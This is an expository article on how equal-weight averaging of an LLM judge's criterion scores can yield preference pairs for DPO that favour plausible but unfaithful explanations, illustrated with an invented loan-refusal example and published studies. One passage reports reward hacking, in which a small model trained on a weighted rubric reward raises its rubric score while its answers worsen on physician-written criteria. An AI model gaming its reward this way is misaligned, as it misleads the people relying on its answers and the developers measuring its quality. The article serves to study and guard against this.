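# Equal weights when a language model judges explanations, and the misleading preference pairs they can produce

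## From judged explanations to preference pairs

In machine learning, an explanation is a text that describes why a model gave an output, or why an answer is right or wrong. Language models write explanations fluently, and developers who want to improve them need a way to tell which are better. Human ratings are slow to collect, so developers often use a judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare texts. They can then turn the judge's scores into training data for the model that writes the explanations.

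A model generates several explanations of the same case. The judge scores each one on several criteria, such as clarity or completeness, using a rubric that lists the criteria and explains how to score them. The developer combines each explanation's scores into a total, then compares two explanations and labels the one with the higher total "chosen" and the other "rejected". The two explanations and their shared prompt make up a preference pair. The developer trains the model on many such pairs, often with direct preference optimization (DPO).

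*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) describes a system that explains why a recommender suggested an item. Two language models wrote alternative explanations, and prompted judges scored them on correctness, informativeness and linguistic quality. The researchers used those scores to build preference pairs for DPO. They had first adjusted the judge prompts by hand against human-labelled examples, which matters because the pairs and the training that uses them depend on what the judges reward.

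### What counts as a good explanation

There is no standard list of criteria. One of the more careful attempts is *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025), which collected the qualities that earlier work had looked for in explanations and kept eight. Its rubric, Rubrik, sorts explanations into three types, each of which must also meet the requirements of the simpler ones. The rubric comes with CUBE, a dataset of 26,000 explanations.

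| Type | What it contains | Criteria it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | A decision and a reason for it | Grammaticality, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness, coherence |
| Justification | The same, plus evidence | Plausibility of the evidence |
| Argument | The same, plus emotional appeals or qualifiers | Clarity of the writer's stance |

Cohesion refers to explicit connections between sentences, such as linking words, while coherence refers to whether the ideas make sense together. Conciseness means that the text has no redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary sentences. Word choice and appropriateness depend on context, so an evaluator has to define the task, the audience and the goal before scoring anything.

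In Rubrik, the evaluator answers yes or no on each criterion. There is no total score, and a single "no" makes the explanation a bad one of its type. In practice, conciseness accounted for about 97% of the bad commentaries from open-source models and 99% of those from closed ones.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left faithfulness, completeness and clarity out of their rubric, though all three were among the qualities they had collected. They dropped fidelity, which is closely related to faithfulness, because it concerns the internal workings of AI models and they wanted a general-purpose rubric. They dropped clarity because they could not find a precise enough definition. They also state that the rubric does not test whether an explanation is true.

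Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, use a shorter rubric that looks more like what developers usually put in a judge prompt. FaithLens is a model that checks whether a document supports a claim and explains its verdict. To evaluate the explanations, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the claim, the document and the explanation, and asked for three scores from 1 to 5. Readability covers clear structure and logical order. Helpfulness is how well the text guides a user to understand the conclusion. Informativeness is how detailed and specific the content is. (The "faithfulness" in the model's name means that a document supports a claim, which is a different thing from the faithfulness of an explanation. The judge also played no part in training, which used reinforcement learning with other rewards.)

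The FaithLens prompt gives credit for detail "even beyond what is strictly needed" to justify the verdict, but an explanation with such detail fails under Rubrik. A developer who chooses between the two rubrics is therefore deciding what makes a good explanation before setting any weights.

The scores also depend on the judge. When Si and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5-mini as the judge, the readability score of GPT-4.1's own explanations fell from 99.8% to 95.3%, while their other two scores moved by less than a percentage point. Si and colleagues read this as a sign that a judge favours its own writing, but most of the drop probably reflects GPT-5-mini being stricter about readability in general, since GPT-4o's readability score fell by nearly as much, from 94.4% to 90.2%.

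### Faithfulness and plausibility

Neither rubric measures faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reports what actually caused the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that an explanation can have either quality without the other. A model can make a wrong prediction and faithfully explain how it got there, or it can give a convincing explanation that omits the factors behind its prediction.

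Suppose that a lender's model refuses an application mainly because of the applicant's postcode, but the explanation cites a low income. If the income really is low, the explanation matches the file and sounds like something a loan officer would write, even though it gives the wrong cause.

A judge that reads only the text can assess plausibility fairly directly, because plausibility depends on a text and a reader, and the judge is a kind of reader. It may be the wrong kind of reader, though. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a layperson may accept a medical explanation in which a doctor would spot the flaw. Faithfulness is harder to assess because it depends on how the text relates to the computation that produced the output, which the judge can't see. A judge that also has the application can catch some failures, such as an explanation that cites missed payments when the model received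 no payment history, but it can't tell whether the model relied on the postcode.

If the prompt asks for a faithfulness score anyway, the judge will return one, but the score will probably track plausibility. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gives some indirect evidence for this from judges that handle images as well as text. When the researchers kept the candidate answers and their correctness fixed and changed only the accompanying explanations, the judges' verdicts shifted, by amounts that varied with the judge, the dataset and the protocol. The evidence is indirect because those judges were rating answers rather than the faithfulness of explanations, but it shows that persuasive text can shift a verdict.

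Measuring faithfulness properly takes evidence about the model. Because nobody has access to the ground truth, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, check whether a model's behaviour is consistent with its explanations. They find that the result depends on the model, the task and the type of explanation. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) identifies the concepts in the input that most affect the model's answers, then checks whether the explanation mentions them. Similar evidence can even replace the judge. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), researchers sampled five explanations per question and ranked them by attribution alignment, a score based on estimates of how much each part of the input contributed. They used the top and bottom explanations as the chosen and rejected responses for DPO.

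Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that existing faithfulness tests suit language models. Many tests delete part of the input and check whether the output changes, but a language model may keep predicting a sentiment even after every sentiment-bearing word is deleted. Outputs also vary between identical runs, and a missing comma can change a prediction. These problems are good reasons to treat any single faithfulness score as uncertain, but not to judge explanations by how they read instead. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that efforts to make explanations more plausible may make them less faithful.

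### Three explanations of a refused loan

In an invented example, a lender's model refuses a loan mainly because the applicant's debts are high relative to income. The judge has the application and a record of how the decision changed when the developer altered one entry at a time, so its faithfulness scores don't depend only on the explanations' wording. It scores three explanations of the refusal from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria.

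| Explanation | Faithfulness | Completeness | Clarity | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Explanation A gives the debts as the main reason, in long sentences full of lending jargon. B is short and easy to read, but it gives the applicant's short time in the current job as the main reason and mentions the debts second. The time in the job hardly affected the decision. C gives the same reasons as A in fewer and plainer words. All three cover about the same share of what the applicant needs to know.

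To rank them, the developer has to turn each row into one number. The usual way is a weighted sum:

$$S = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_K s_K$$

Here $K$ is the number of criteria, $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $S$ is the total score. For explanation A, $K$ is 4 and the scores $s_1$ to $s_4$ are 5, 4, 3 and 3. The weights are normally zero or more and add up to 1, which keeps the total on the same scale as the scores.

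Equal weighting sets every weight to $1/K$, and the total becomes the ordinary average:

$$S = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_K}{K}$$

With four criteria, each weight is 0.25. One more point on any criterion adds 0.25 to the total, so high scores on some criteria can make up for a low score on another.

It is easy to adopt equal weights without deciding to. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Process Explanations under Progressive Behavioral-Input Reduction* (2025), a model wrote five explanations of a process for each version of the input. A separate model instance scored them from 1 to 10 on completeness, how well they identified bottlenecks and the improvements they suggested. The overall score requested in the evaluation prompt was the mean of the three. Si and colleagues also average their three criteria, so GPT-4o's scores of 94.4 for readability, 84.8 for helpfulness and 73.0 for informativeness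 become 84.1.

Other developers choose their weights. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a pipeline for general responses, though the same steps would work for explanations. The model produced four candidates per prompt, and a judge scored them. The developers then computed a weighted composite of the judge's scores, the language of the model's reasoning, and the lengths of the reasoning and the response. The highest-scoring eligible candidate became the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring of the other three became the rejected one, if their composites differed by at least 1.0. The chosen response also had to have the longer final answer. A rule like that risks producing confounded pairs, whose labels depend more on something else (here, length) than on the quality the developer wants to teach.

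### Training on the pair

Before DPO, developers usually trained a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high predicted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that they could pursue the same objective by minimising a single loss on the preference pairs:

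$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the margin of pair $i$. For any one pair, the margin is

$$m = \beta \left( \log r_{\text{chosen}} - \log r_{\text{rejected}} \right)$$

The other symbols have these meanings:

- $N$ is the number of preference pairs, so the loss is an average over all of them.
- $r_{\text{chosen}}$ is a ratio of two probabilities of the chosen response, given the prompt. The model in training supplies the top one. The reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, supplies the bottom one.
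- $r_{\text{rejected}}$ is the same ratio for the rejected response.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how closely training holds the model to the reference. A larger value keeps it closer.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Each ratio compares the model with its starting point, so a value of 2 means the response is now twice as likely as it was. The margin is positive when the chosen response has a larger ratio than the rejected one, and the loss falls as the margin rises.

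At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1, the margin is 0 and the loss on every pair is $-\log \sigma(0)$, about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the margin rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.626.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, by an amount that depends on the current margin. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains that every pair starts with the same weight, $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, and that the weight shrinks as the margin grows. The weights later differ between pairs only because the model has learned some pairs better than others.

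Neither formula includes the judge's criterion scores, the total scores, or the score gap, which is the chosen response's total minus the rejected response's. The judge affects the loss only by determining which response is chosen and which is rejected. Training therefore handles a pair with a gap of 0.25 the same way as a pair with a gap of 3.

Human labels can preserve some information about the size of the gap between two responses. Rafailov and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another depends on the difference between their rewards. When two responses are close, people disagree, and over many comparisons the weaker one sometimes wins. A rule that always labels the response with the higher total "chosen" removes this information too, because on a given set of scores, a response that leads by 0.25 wins every time.

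Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, list among DPO's main limitations that it ignores the size of a preference, and they describe variants that address this. ODPO requires a larger margin for pairs with a larger gap. Curri-DPO trains on pairs with large gaps before those with small ones. A developer can also discard pairs with small gaps before training, as the CantoneseLLM developers did. All these methods use the gap as a single number. With four equally weighted criteria, a gap of 0.5 could come from two extra points for clarity or for faithfulness, and training would treat both pairs alike.

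## What an equal-weight average rewards and hides

With equal weights, the three explanations of the refused loan get these totals:

| Explanation | Faithfulness | Completeness | Clarity | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.75 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |

B beats A by half a point, even though B gives the applicant the wrong main reason. B scores two points lower than A on faithfulness but two points higher on both clarity and conciseness, a net gain of two points, or 0.5 when averaged over the four criteria. B and C tie, although C scores two points higher on faithfulness. A developer who builds a preference pair from A and B would label B "chosen" and train the model towards text that reads well but misstates the cause.

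### Weights as exchange rates

A weighted sum fixes how many points on one criterion make up for a lost point on another. If faithfulness falls by one point, the total falls by the weight on faithfulness. To bring the total back to where it was, conciseness has to rise by

$$\frac{w_{\text{faithfulness}}}{w_{\text{conciseness}}}$$

points. Equal weights make this ratio 1, so one point of faithfulness is worth one point of conciseness. Few developers would write that down as a policy, but they adopt it whenever they average the scores.

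This kind of offsetting is usually called compensation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that a plain weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory", so good marks on the extras can offset a failure on something essential. A one-point change also has the same effect everywhere on the scale. A fall in faithfulness from 5 to 4, which might be a slip over a minor factor, lowers the average as much as a fall from 2 to 1. And a point of clarity raises the average as much for a wrong explanation as for a right one.

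How heavily would faithfulness have to count for A to beat B? Give it the weight $w$ and split the rest equally among the other three criteria. A's lead over B is then

$$2w - \frac{4(1-w)}{3}$$

which is positive when $w$ is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4, the other weights are 0.2 each, a point of faithfulness is worth two points of clarity, and A and B tie at 4.0. Anyone who would refuse to trade at two for one should prefer A.

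C also beats A by half a point, but it would win under any positive weights because it matches A on faithfulness and completeness and is better on the other two criteria. In other words, C dominates A. The other pair has the same score gap, but its winner is worse than the loser on at least one criterion.

A developer who chooses equal weights still has to decide what to weight equally. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) uses a Korean writing rubric with 16 criteria grouped into three dimensions (content, organization and expression). Giving each criterion the same weight raised the essay groups' average scores by 2.04 to 5.44 points on a 100-point scale. Giving each dimension the same weight changed them by 0.06 to 5.92 points.

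The same choice can determine which explanation wins in the loan example. Clarity and conciseness both concern the writing, so a developer could reasonably average them into one style score and then weight faithfulness, completeness and style equally. A and B now tie at 4.0, and C wins with 4.33.

The number of criteria on a topic therefore works as a hidden weight, and some topics are easier to split into criteria than others. A rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics it analysed went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to check whether something is true or that forbid something. Applied to explanations, a checklist like that would give completeness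 many entries and faithfulness perhaps one. (A criterion's real influence, its effective weight, also depends on how much its scores vary.)

### Explingo's grader

The loan scores are invented, but *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) reports real scores that show the same kind of trade-off. Its system starts from SHAP values, which estimate how far each input feature pushed a model's prediction up or down. A component called the Narrator uses GPT-4o to turn a list of SHAP values into a few sentences of prose, called a narrative. Another component, the Grader, scores the narrative on four metrics.

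| Metric | What it measures | Raw scale | Constant | Maximum contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the values and directions in the narrative match the SHAP list | 0 or 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Completeness | Whether it covers every feature, with its value and direction | 0, 1 or 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fluency | How closely its style matches hand-written examples | 0 to 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Conciseness | Its length, given the number of features | 0 to 4 | 1 | 4 |

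Accuracy is the closest of these to faithfulness. The Grader has the SHAP list, so it can check the text against evidence about the model, but the check depends on how well the SHAP values describe the model. A narrative that omits a feature can still be accurate. GPT-4o grades accuracy, completeness and fluency five times each, and the Grader takes the average. Zytek and colleagues adjusted the accuracy and completeness prompts by hand until each agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 test narratives.

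Conciseness needs no language model. If a narrative has $n$ words and covers $f$ features, and the user allows $m$ words per feature, then

$$\text{conciseness} = \begin{cases} 4 & \text{if } n \le fm \\ 4\left(2 - \dfrac{n}{fm}\right) & \text{if } fm < n < 2fm \\ 0 & \text{if } n \ge 2fm \end{cases}$$

With four features and 12 words allowed for each, a narrative of 48 words scores 4, one of 72 words scores 2, and one of 96 words scores 0.

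The total grade $G$ is

$$G = 4 \times \text{accuracy} + 2 \times \text{completeness} + \text{fluency} + \text{conciseness}$$

The constants only cancel the differences between the scales, though they may look as if they favour accuracy. Each metric can contribute up to 4 points, for a maximum of 16, so the metrics are weighted equally unless users change the constants. A narrative loses four points for getting a fact wrong, and also for running to twice the allowed length. An inaccurate narrative of 48 words would tie with an accurate one of 96 words if they matched on fluency and completeness.

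Zytek and colleagues tried prompts with and without example narratives, on nine small datasets about house prices, poisonous mushrooms, PDF malware and students' results. Adding one hand-written example had these effects, with each metric on its 4-point scale:

| | No examples | One hand-written example | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.000 | 3.289 | −0.711 |
| Completeness | 4.000 | 3.511 | −0.489 |
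| Fluency | 2.467 | 3.622 | +1.155 |
| Conciseness | 0.850 | 3.749 | +2.899 |
| Total | 11.317 | 14.171 | +2.854 |

The total rose by about a quarter, entirely because of conciseness. The other three metrics together fell by 0.045. Some of the gain was almost guaranteed, because the researchers took both the target style and the target length from the hand-written examples. Without an example in the prompt, the Narrator had no information about either. The accuracy score of 3.289 out of 4 means that roughly 18% of the accuracy grades were zeros, whereas before there were none.

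One dataset shows how much the other metrics can make up for inaccuracy. Zytek and colleagues broke down the results for their two best settings, both of which combined one hand-written example with others that the system had generated. On a malware dataset named PDF 2, accuracy was 0.000, but completeness was 3.040, fluency 3.840 and conciseness 3.949, for a total of 10.829. The Grader had marked the narratives inaccurate every time, yet they received 68% of the maximum score. Their total was less than half a point below the average for the prompt with no examples, which had perfect accuracy and completeness.

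Some of these zeros may be the Grader's mistakes, as the researchers suspected. On one mushroom dataset, it gave 0 for accuracy to a narrative that correctly reported the SHAP values. They speculated that GPT-4o was being cautious about poisonous mushrooms. For PDF 2, they suspected that the Grader lacked context. The hand-written examples used phrases like "the larger file size", and the Grader wasn't told what size was normal, so it may have treated such comparisons as errors. But the Narrator wasn't told either, so it was guessing when it called a file large, and a zero for accuracy is at least defensible.

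These doubts affect the main comparison too. With one hand-written example, accuracy varied a lot around its average (±1.35), which suggests that a few bad datasets caused much of the fall. If PDF 2 scored zero there as well, it would account for 0.44 points of the 0.711-point fall. So the evidence that examples make narratives less accurate in general is weaker than the averages suggest. The doubts don't affect the arithmetic of the total, which would have risen just as much if every zero had been deserved.

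The highest total, 15.034, came from one hand-written example plus three generated ones. The system kept a generated example only if it had full marks for accuracy, completeness and fluency and at least 3.5 for conciseness. That setting scored 3.800 for accuracy and 3.7 for both fluency and conciseness, so most of the accuracy loss looks avoidable. However, accuracy averages 3.21 in the breakdown by dataset, so the overall figure of 3.800 published for both settings can't be a plain average over the nine datasets.

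### A result near zero

Opposite movements can also cancel out. Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026), in *Reading Between the Citations*, compared two systems that answer questions about research papers. The baseline searched the papers' text in the standard way. The other system also used a claim network, which is a database of what the papers say about one another, to find relevant passages. GPT-4o compared the two answers to each of 15 questions on four criteria. In the first of three runs, the claim-network system had these results:

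| Criterion | Weight | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Factual correctness | 2.0 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Multi-source integration | 1.5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Conciseness | 0.3 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

(One of the study's tables has a loss in place of one of the ties on factual correctness, but the pooled counts and the published margin both imply that there was none.)

The claim-network system combined sources better than the baseline but was less concise. Its weighted margin was +0.044, on a scale where +1 would mean winning every criterion on every question. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that the two systems gave much the same answers. Ding and colleagues deliberately gave conciseness a low weight. With equal weights, the margin would have been −0.033 and the baseline would have won.

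This is very weak evidence about claim networks. With 15 questions and mostly ties, a few verdicts can decide the result, and the pattern didn't last. Over all three runs, the claim-network system won 13 comparisons and lost 12 on integration, and won 10 and lost 15 on conciseness. Neither difference is statistically significant, and both reversed in the third run. The pooled margin is about +0.055 with the study's weights and +0.017 with equal weights. The first run still illustrates how opposite results can cancel in a weighted total, but it doesn't establish that the system trades brevity for breadth.

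### How much of the score survives a failure

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, propose a measure of how far a rubric allows compensation. Failure score retention is the share of the full score that a response keeps if it fails one core criterion and satisfies all the others. When the core criteria have different weights, the measure takes the worst case, which is the core criterion with the lowest weight. If all the weights are positive and add up to 1, then

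$$\text{failure score retention} = 1 - \min_{k \in \text{core}} w_k$$

Take a rubric of $K$ pass/fail criteria with equal weights. A response that passes everything scores $K \times 1/K = 1$. Failing any one criterion removes $1/K$, so the response keeps

$$1 - \frac{1}{K}$$

Under equal weights, an explanation that fails one criterion and passes the rest scores 75% on a four-criterion rubric and 95% on a 20-criterion rubric. Each criterion a developer adds reduces the penalty for failing the ones that matter most. On the 20-criterion rubric, an explanation that fails only faithfulness scores 95%, higher than the 90% for a faithful one with two small style faults.

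The result is much the same with scores from 1 to 5. An explanation that scores 1 for faithfulness and 5 for everything else averages 4.0, which is enough to beat A.

Unequal weights can be worse than equal ones. Aich and colleagues describe an invented rubric for a memo that must make a recommendation. It awards five points each for the right filename, one reported figure and clear headings, but only one point for the recommendation. A memo that gets the recommendation wrong can still score 15 of the 16 points, or 94%. With equal weights, it could score at most 75%. In their better version of the rubric, the recommendation earns five of the nine points, so a memo without it can score at most 44%.

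They also calculated the measure for 60 rubrics that human experts had written for two benchmarks of AI agents. The average was 0.950, the same as for an equal-weight rubric with 20 criteria. That figure depends on which criteria count as core, which GPT-5.5 decided by simulating a panel of five experts. It is also a worst case, based on the core criterion with the least weight, and failing a more heavily weighted one would lower the score more.

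Retention describes what a rubric permits, not whether a model takes advantage of it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that a model can do so. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer medical questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the results. Reminding the patient to drink water could add as much to the reward as recognising how urgent a case was, though the reminder is far easier to write.

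The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria of the kind used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. The incentive existed before training. When the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 cases, naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

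The weighted sum caused only part of the problem. When the researchers kept the wording of every criterion but gave credit only if all the criteria in a group were met, the physicians' score rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Their training also used the size of the reward, which DPO does not. But the labels in a preference pair come from the same kind of total, so easily earned points that outweigh a serious omission will decide the label too.

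### The case for averaging anyway

The main argument for a single number is that people can use it. The OECD, which publishes composite indexes of its own, repeats the standard defence that they are "much easier to interpret" than many separate indicators. It also warns that users often misread such indexes because they can't tell how the publisher built them. An equal-weight average reduces that risk because anyone with the criterion scores can recompute it, and nobody can adjust the weights afterwards to make a favourite win.

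Even with a transparent formula, a reader who sees only a total of 4.25 can't tell whether it belongs to B or to C. Reporting the criterion scores next to the total, as Zytek and colleagues did, solves this. Without those scores, the fall in accuracy in their results would be hidden.

Equal weights also protect against badly chosen weights. Aich and colleagues could compare the experts' weights with the simulated panel's ratings in 48 of their 60 rubrics. In 10 of those 48, the experts tended to give more weight to the criteria that the panel considered less essential. Equal weights would probably have been better in those 10 rubrics.

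Sometimes a reader wants a gain on one criterion to make up for a loss on another. Without examples, Explingo's Narrator wrote for house buyers that the living area raised the price "by 16382.07 units". The researchers preferred wording like "about $16,000", which is less precise but much more useful. Compensation also did no visible harm in some of the tasks in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. For creative and other writing, training on a weighted sum improved the score on the separate criteria by 16.0 points, though the researchers couldn't say why.

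### When a fall is a price and when it is a defect

An average treats the value of each criterion as independent of the others. This is roughly true for some pairs of criteria and badly wrong for others. Whether two criteria are independent is a good guide to whether a lower score on one of them is acceptable.

Suppose a shorter version of C leaves out a factor that barely affected the lender's decision. Completeness falls from 4 to 3, clarity and conciseness rise to 5, and the average rises to 4.5. The applicant loses a detail but gets a text that is still true and easier to follow. The omission doesn't make the gains in clarity and conciseness less valuable, so a developer might reasonably accept it.

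B's fall on faithfulness is different because an applicant who reads B will think the main problem was a short time in the current job, and may wait a year and reapply without paying off any debt. Greater clarity doesn't compensate for this error, since a clear statement of the wrong reason is more likely to mislead than a muddled one. The average adds four points for qualities that are worth little, or do harm, when the content is wrong. This is the strongest argument for a minimum standard on faithfulness, which would reject B before any averaging.

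It also matters whether the loss was necessary. If A and B were the only explanations available, a developer could argue about which served the applicant better. But C shows that a plainer text could have kept the right reason, so B's improvement didn't require the loss. A developer with several candidates can check whether a loss was necessary by looking for one that has most of the improvement without it.

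Some drops in score are too small to interpret. If a judge gives the same explanation 5 for faithfulness on one reading and 4 on the next, a one-point difference between two explanations may be noise, and treating it as a defect would throw away good text.

Whether the one-point fall in completeness is a defect can also depend on the reader's purpose. The factor missing from the shorter version of C hardly matters to the applicant, but an auditor checking whether the lender used any prohibited information would need to see every factor, including those with little effect.

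## Preparing the scores: why equal weights do not give equal influence

A criterion with a weight of 0.25 can still have no influence on which explanation wins. If a judge gives every explanation 5 for clarity, clarity adds 1.25 to every total, so the ranking doesn't change.

Researchers in educational measurement studied this problem long before language models existed, because exam results and school ratings also combine several scores. They distinguish a criterion's nominal weight, which is its weight in the formula, from its effective weight, which is the share of the variation in total scores that it accounts for.

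### Calculating an effective weight

The effective weight of criterion $k$ is

$$e_k = \frac{w_k \operatorname{Cov}(s_k, S)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}$$

$\operatorname{Var}(S)$ is the variance of the total scores, the square of their standard deviation, and measures how spread out they are. $\operatorname{Cov}(s_k, S)$ is the covariance of the criterion with the total. It is large when explanations that score high on the criterion also tend to have high totals, and negative when those explanations tend to have low totals. The effective weights add up to 1 because the total is the weighted sum of the criterion scores.

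Shear and Nath (2024), in *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings*, recommend this definition, which they take from a 1970 review by Wang and Stanley. There are other ways to define influence, but this one is widely used and easy to interpret. Written out in full, the numerator is

$$w_k^2 \operatorname{Var}(s_k) + \sum_{j \neq k} w_k w_j \operatorname{Cov}(s_k, s_j)$$

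So a criterion gains influence from a larger weight, from scores that vary more, and from rising and falling together with other criteria.

To see the effect of spread alone, take three equally weighted criteria whose scores are independent of one another:

| Criterion | Standard deviation | Variance | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.2 | 0.04 | 3.7% |
| Completeness | 0.2 | 0.04 | 3.7% |
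| Clarity | 1.0 | 1.00 | 92.6% |

The variances add up to 1.08, and clarity accounts for 1.00 of that, or about 93%. The weights don't affect this share because they are equal. If the scores follow a bell curve, the clearer of two explanations gets the higher total about 91% of the time, while the more faithful one does about 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Overlap between criteria can have a similar effect even when every criterion has the same spread. Suppose that four criteria each have a variance of 1. Faithfulness is uncorrelated with the rest, but completeness, clarity and conciseness correlate at 0.8 with one another. Faithfulness contributes 1 to the variance of the summed scores, and each of the others contributes $1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6$, for a total of 8.8. Faithfulness therefore accounts for $1/8.8$, or about 11%, of the variance, and each of the others for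 about 30%. The more faithful of two explanations gets the higher total score about 61% of the time, compared with 67% if none of the criteria were correlated.

Real ratings can even reverse the order of the weights. Colorado rates its high schools on students' achievement, their growth and their readiness for college or work, and gives growth the largest weight because it considers growth the better measure of a school. Shear and Nath calculated the effective weights from the scores of 420 schools:

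| Indicator | Variance | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 475.4 | 30% | 38.8% |
| Growth | 167.5 | 40% | 28.7% |
| Readiness | 368.1 | 30% | 32.5% |

Growth had the least influence of the three indicators because schools differed least on it. All three were percentages of the available points, which shows that scores on a common scale can still have unequal spreads.

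Shear and Nath point out that a mismatch like this doesn't make the ratings wrong, and the same is true of explanations. If all the candidates are equally complete, completeness shouldn't decide between them, and its effective weight should be zero. The mistake is to assume, without checking, that equal weighting has given faithfulness a quarter of the influence.

### Influence on preference pairs

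A preference label depends on the difference between two explanations, so a developer who builds pairs should look at the effective weights of the differences. Let $d_k$ be the first explanation's score on criterion $k$ minus the second's, and let $D$ be the difference between their totals. Then $D = w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_K d_K$, which has the same form as the total score, and the same formula applies:

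$$e_k = \frac{w_k \operatorname{Cov}(d_k, D)}{\operatorname{Var}(D)}$$

If the developer draws both explanations independently from one pool, the covariance and the variance both double, so the effective weights stay the same.

The three explanations of the refused loan give these differences:

| Pair | Faithfulness | Completeness | Clarity | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 |
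| A − C | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| B − C | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Which explanation comes first is arbitrary, so the average difference over both orders is zero. The covariance is then just the average product. For faithfulness and the total, this is $(2 \times -0.5 + 0 + 0)/3 = -1/3$. The variance of the total is $(0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 1/6$. The effective weight of faithfulness is therefore

$$0.25 \times \frac{-1/3}{1/6} = -0.5$$

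or −50%. Completeness has 0%, and clarity and conciseness have 75% each. A negative effective weight means that explanations with higher totals tend to be less faithful, even though faithfulness has a positive weight in the formula. Three explanations are far too few for a reliable estimate, but a developer with thousands of pairs can do the same sum.

Shear and Nath mention that effective weights can be negative but assume that this won't happen for schools, since a school that does well on one indicator tends to do well on the others. That assumption is less safe for explanations, because a simple but wrong reason is often easier to state clearly than the right one.

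Developers should also base the calculation on differences between explanations of the same case, rather than on variation across the whole dataset. Suppose complicated loan files always get incomplete explanations and simple files always get complete ones. Completeness then varies a lot across the dataset, but two explanations of the same file never differ on it, so it can't determine which one is preferred.

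### Where the unequal spread comes from

Judges tend to give high scores, which leaves little room to tell good responses apart. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts, each with a response that an existing dataset had labelled "chosen" and one labelled "rejected". Each judge scored every response ten times, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. On the 1-to-10 scale, the chosen responses often averaged above 8, but two of the stronger judges gave even the rejected ones averages of 7 to 8.

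Ties were common as a result. On the 5-point scale, Llama 70B gave the higher score to the response that GPT-4 preferred in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in another 42.5%. The 10-point scale cut ties to 27.1%. Of that 15.4-point drop, about 11 points became agreements with GPT-4 and about 4 became disagreements. The finer scale therefore recovered some real differences but also added some errors.

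These were overall ratings. When criteria are scored separately, scores often bunch more on some criteria than on others, so equal weights don't give them equal influence. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a judge scored learning activities designed by several AI systems. Every system scored near the maximum on some criteria, including inclusivity, so those criteria could barely affect the ranking. Experienced teachers in the same study described clear differences in creativity and usefulness, which suggests that the judge or its rubric missed something.

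Unequal scales are easier to spot. If one criterion runs from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 5, and scores are spread the same way over both, the 10-point criterion has twice the standard deviation and four times the variance. Constants like Explingo's correct for the length of a scale, but not for how much of the scale the judge uses.

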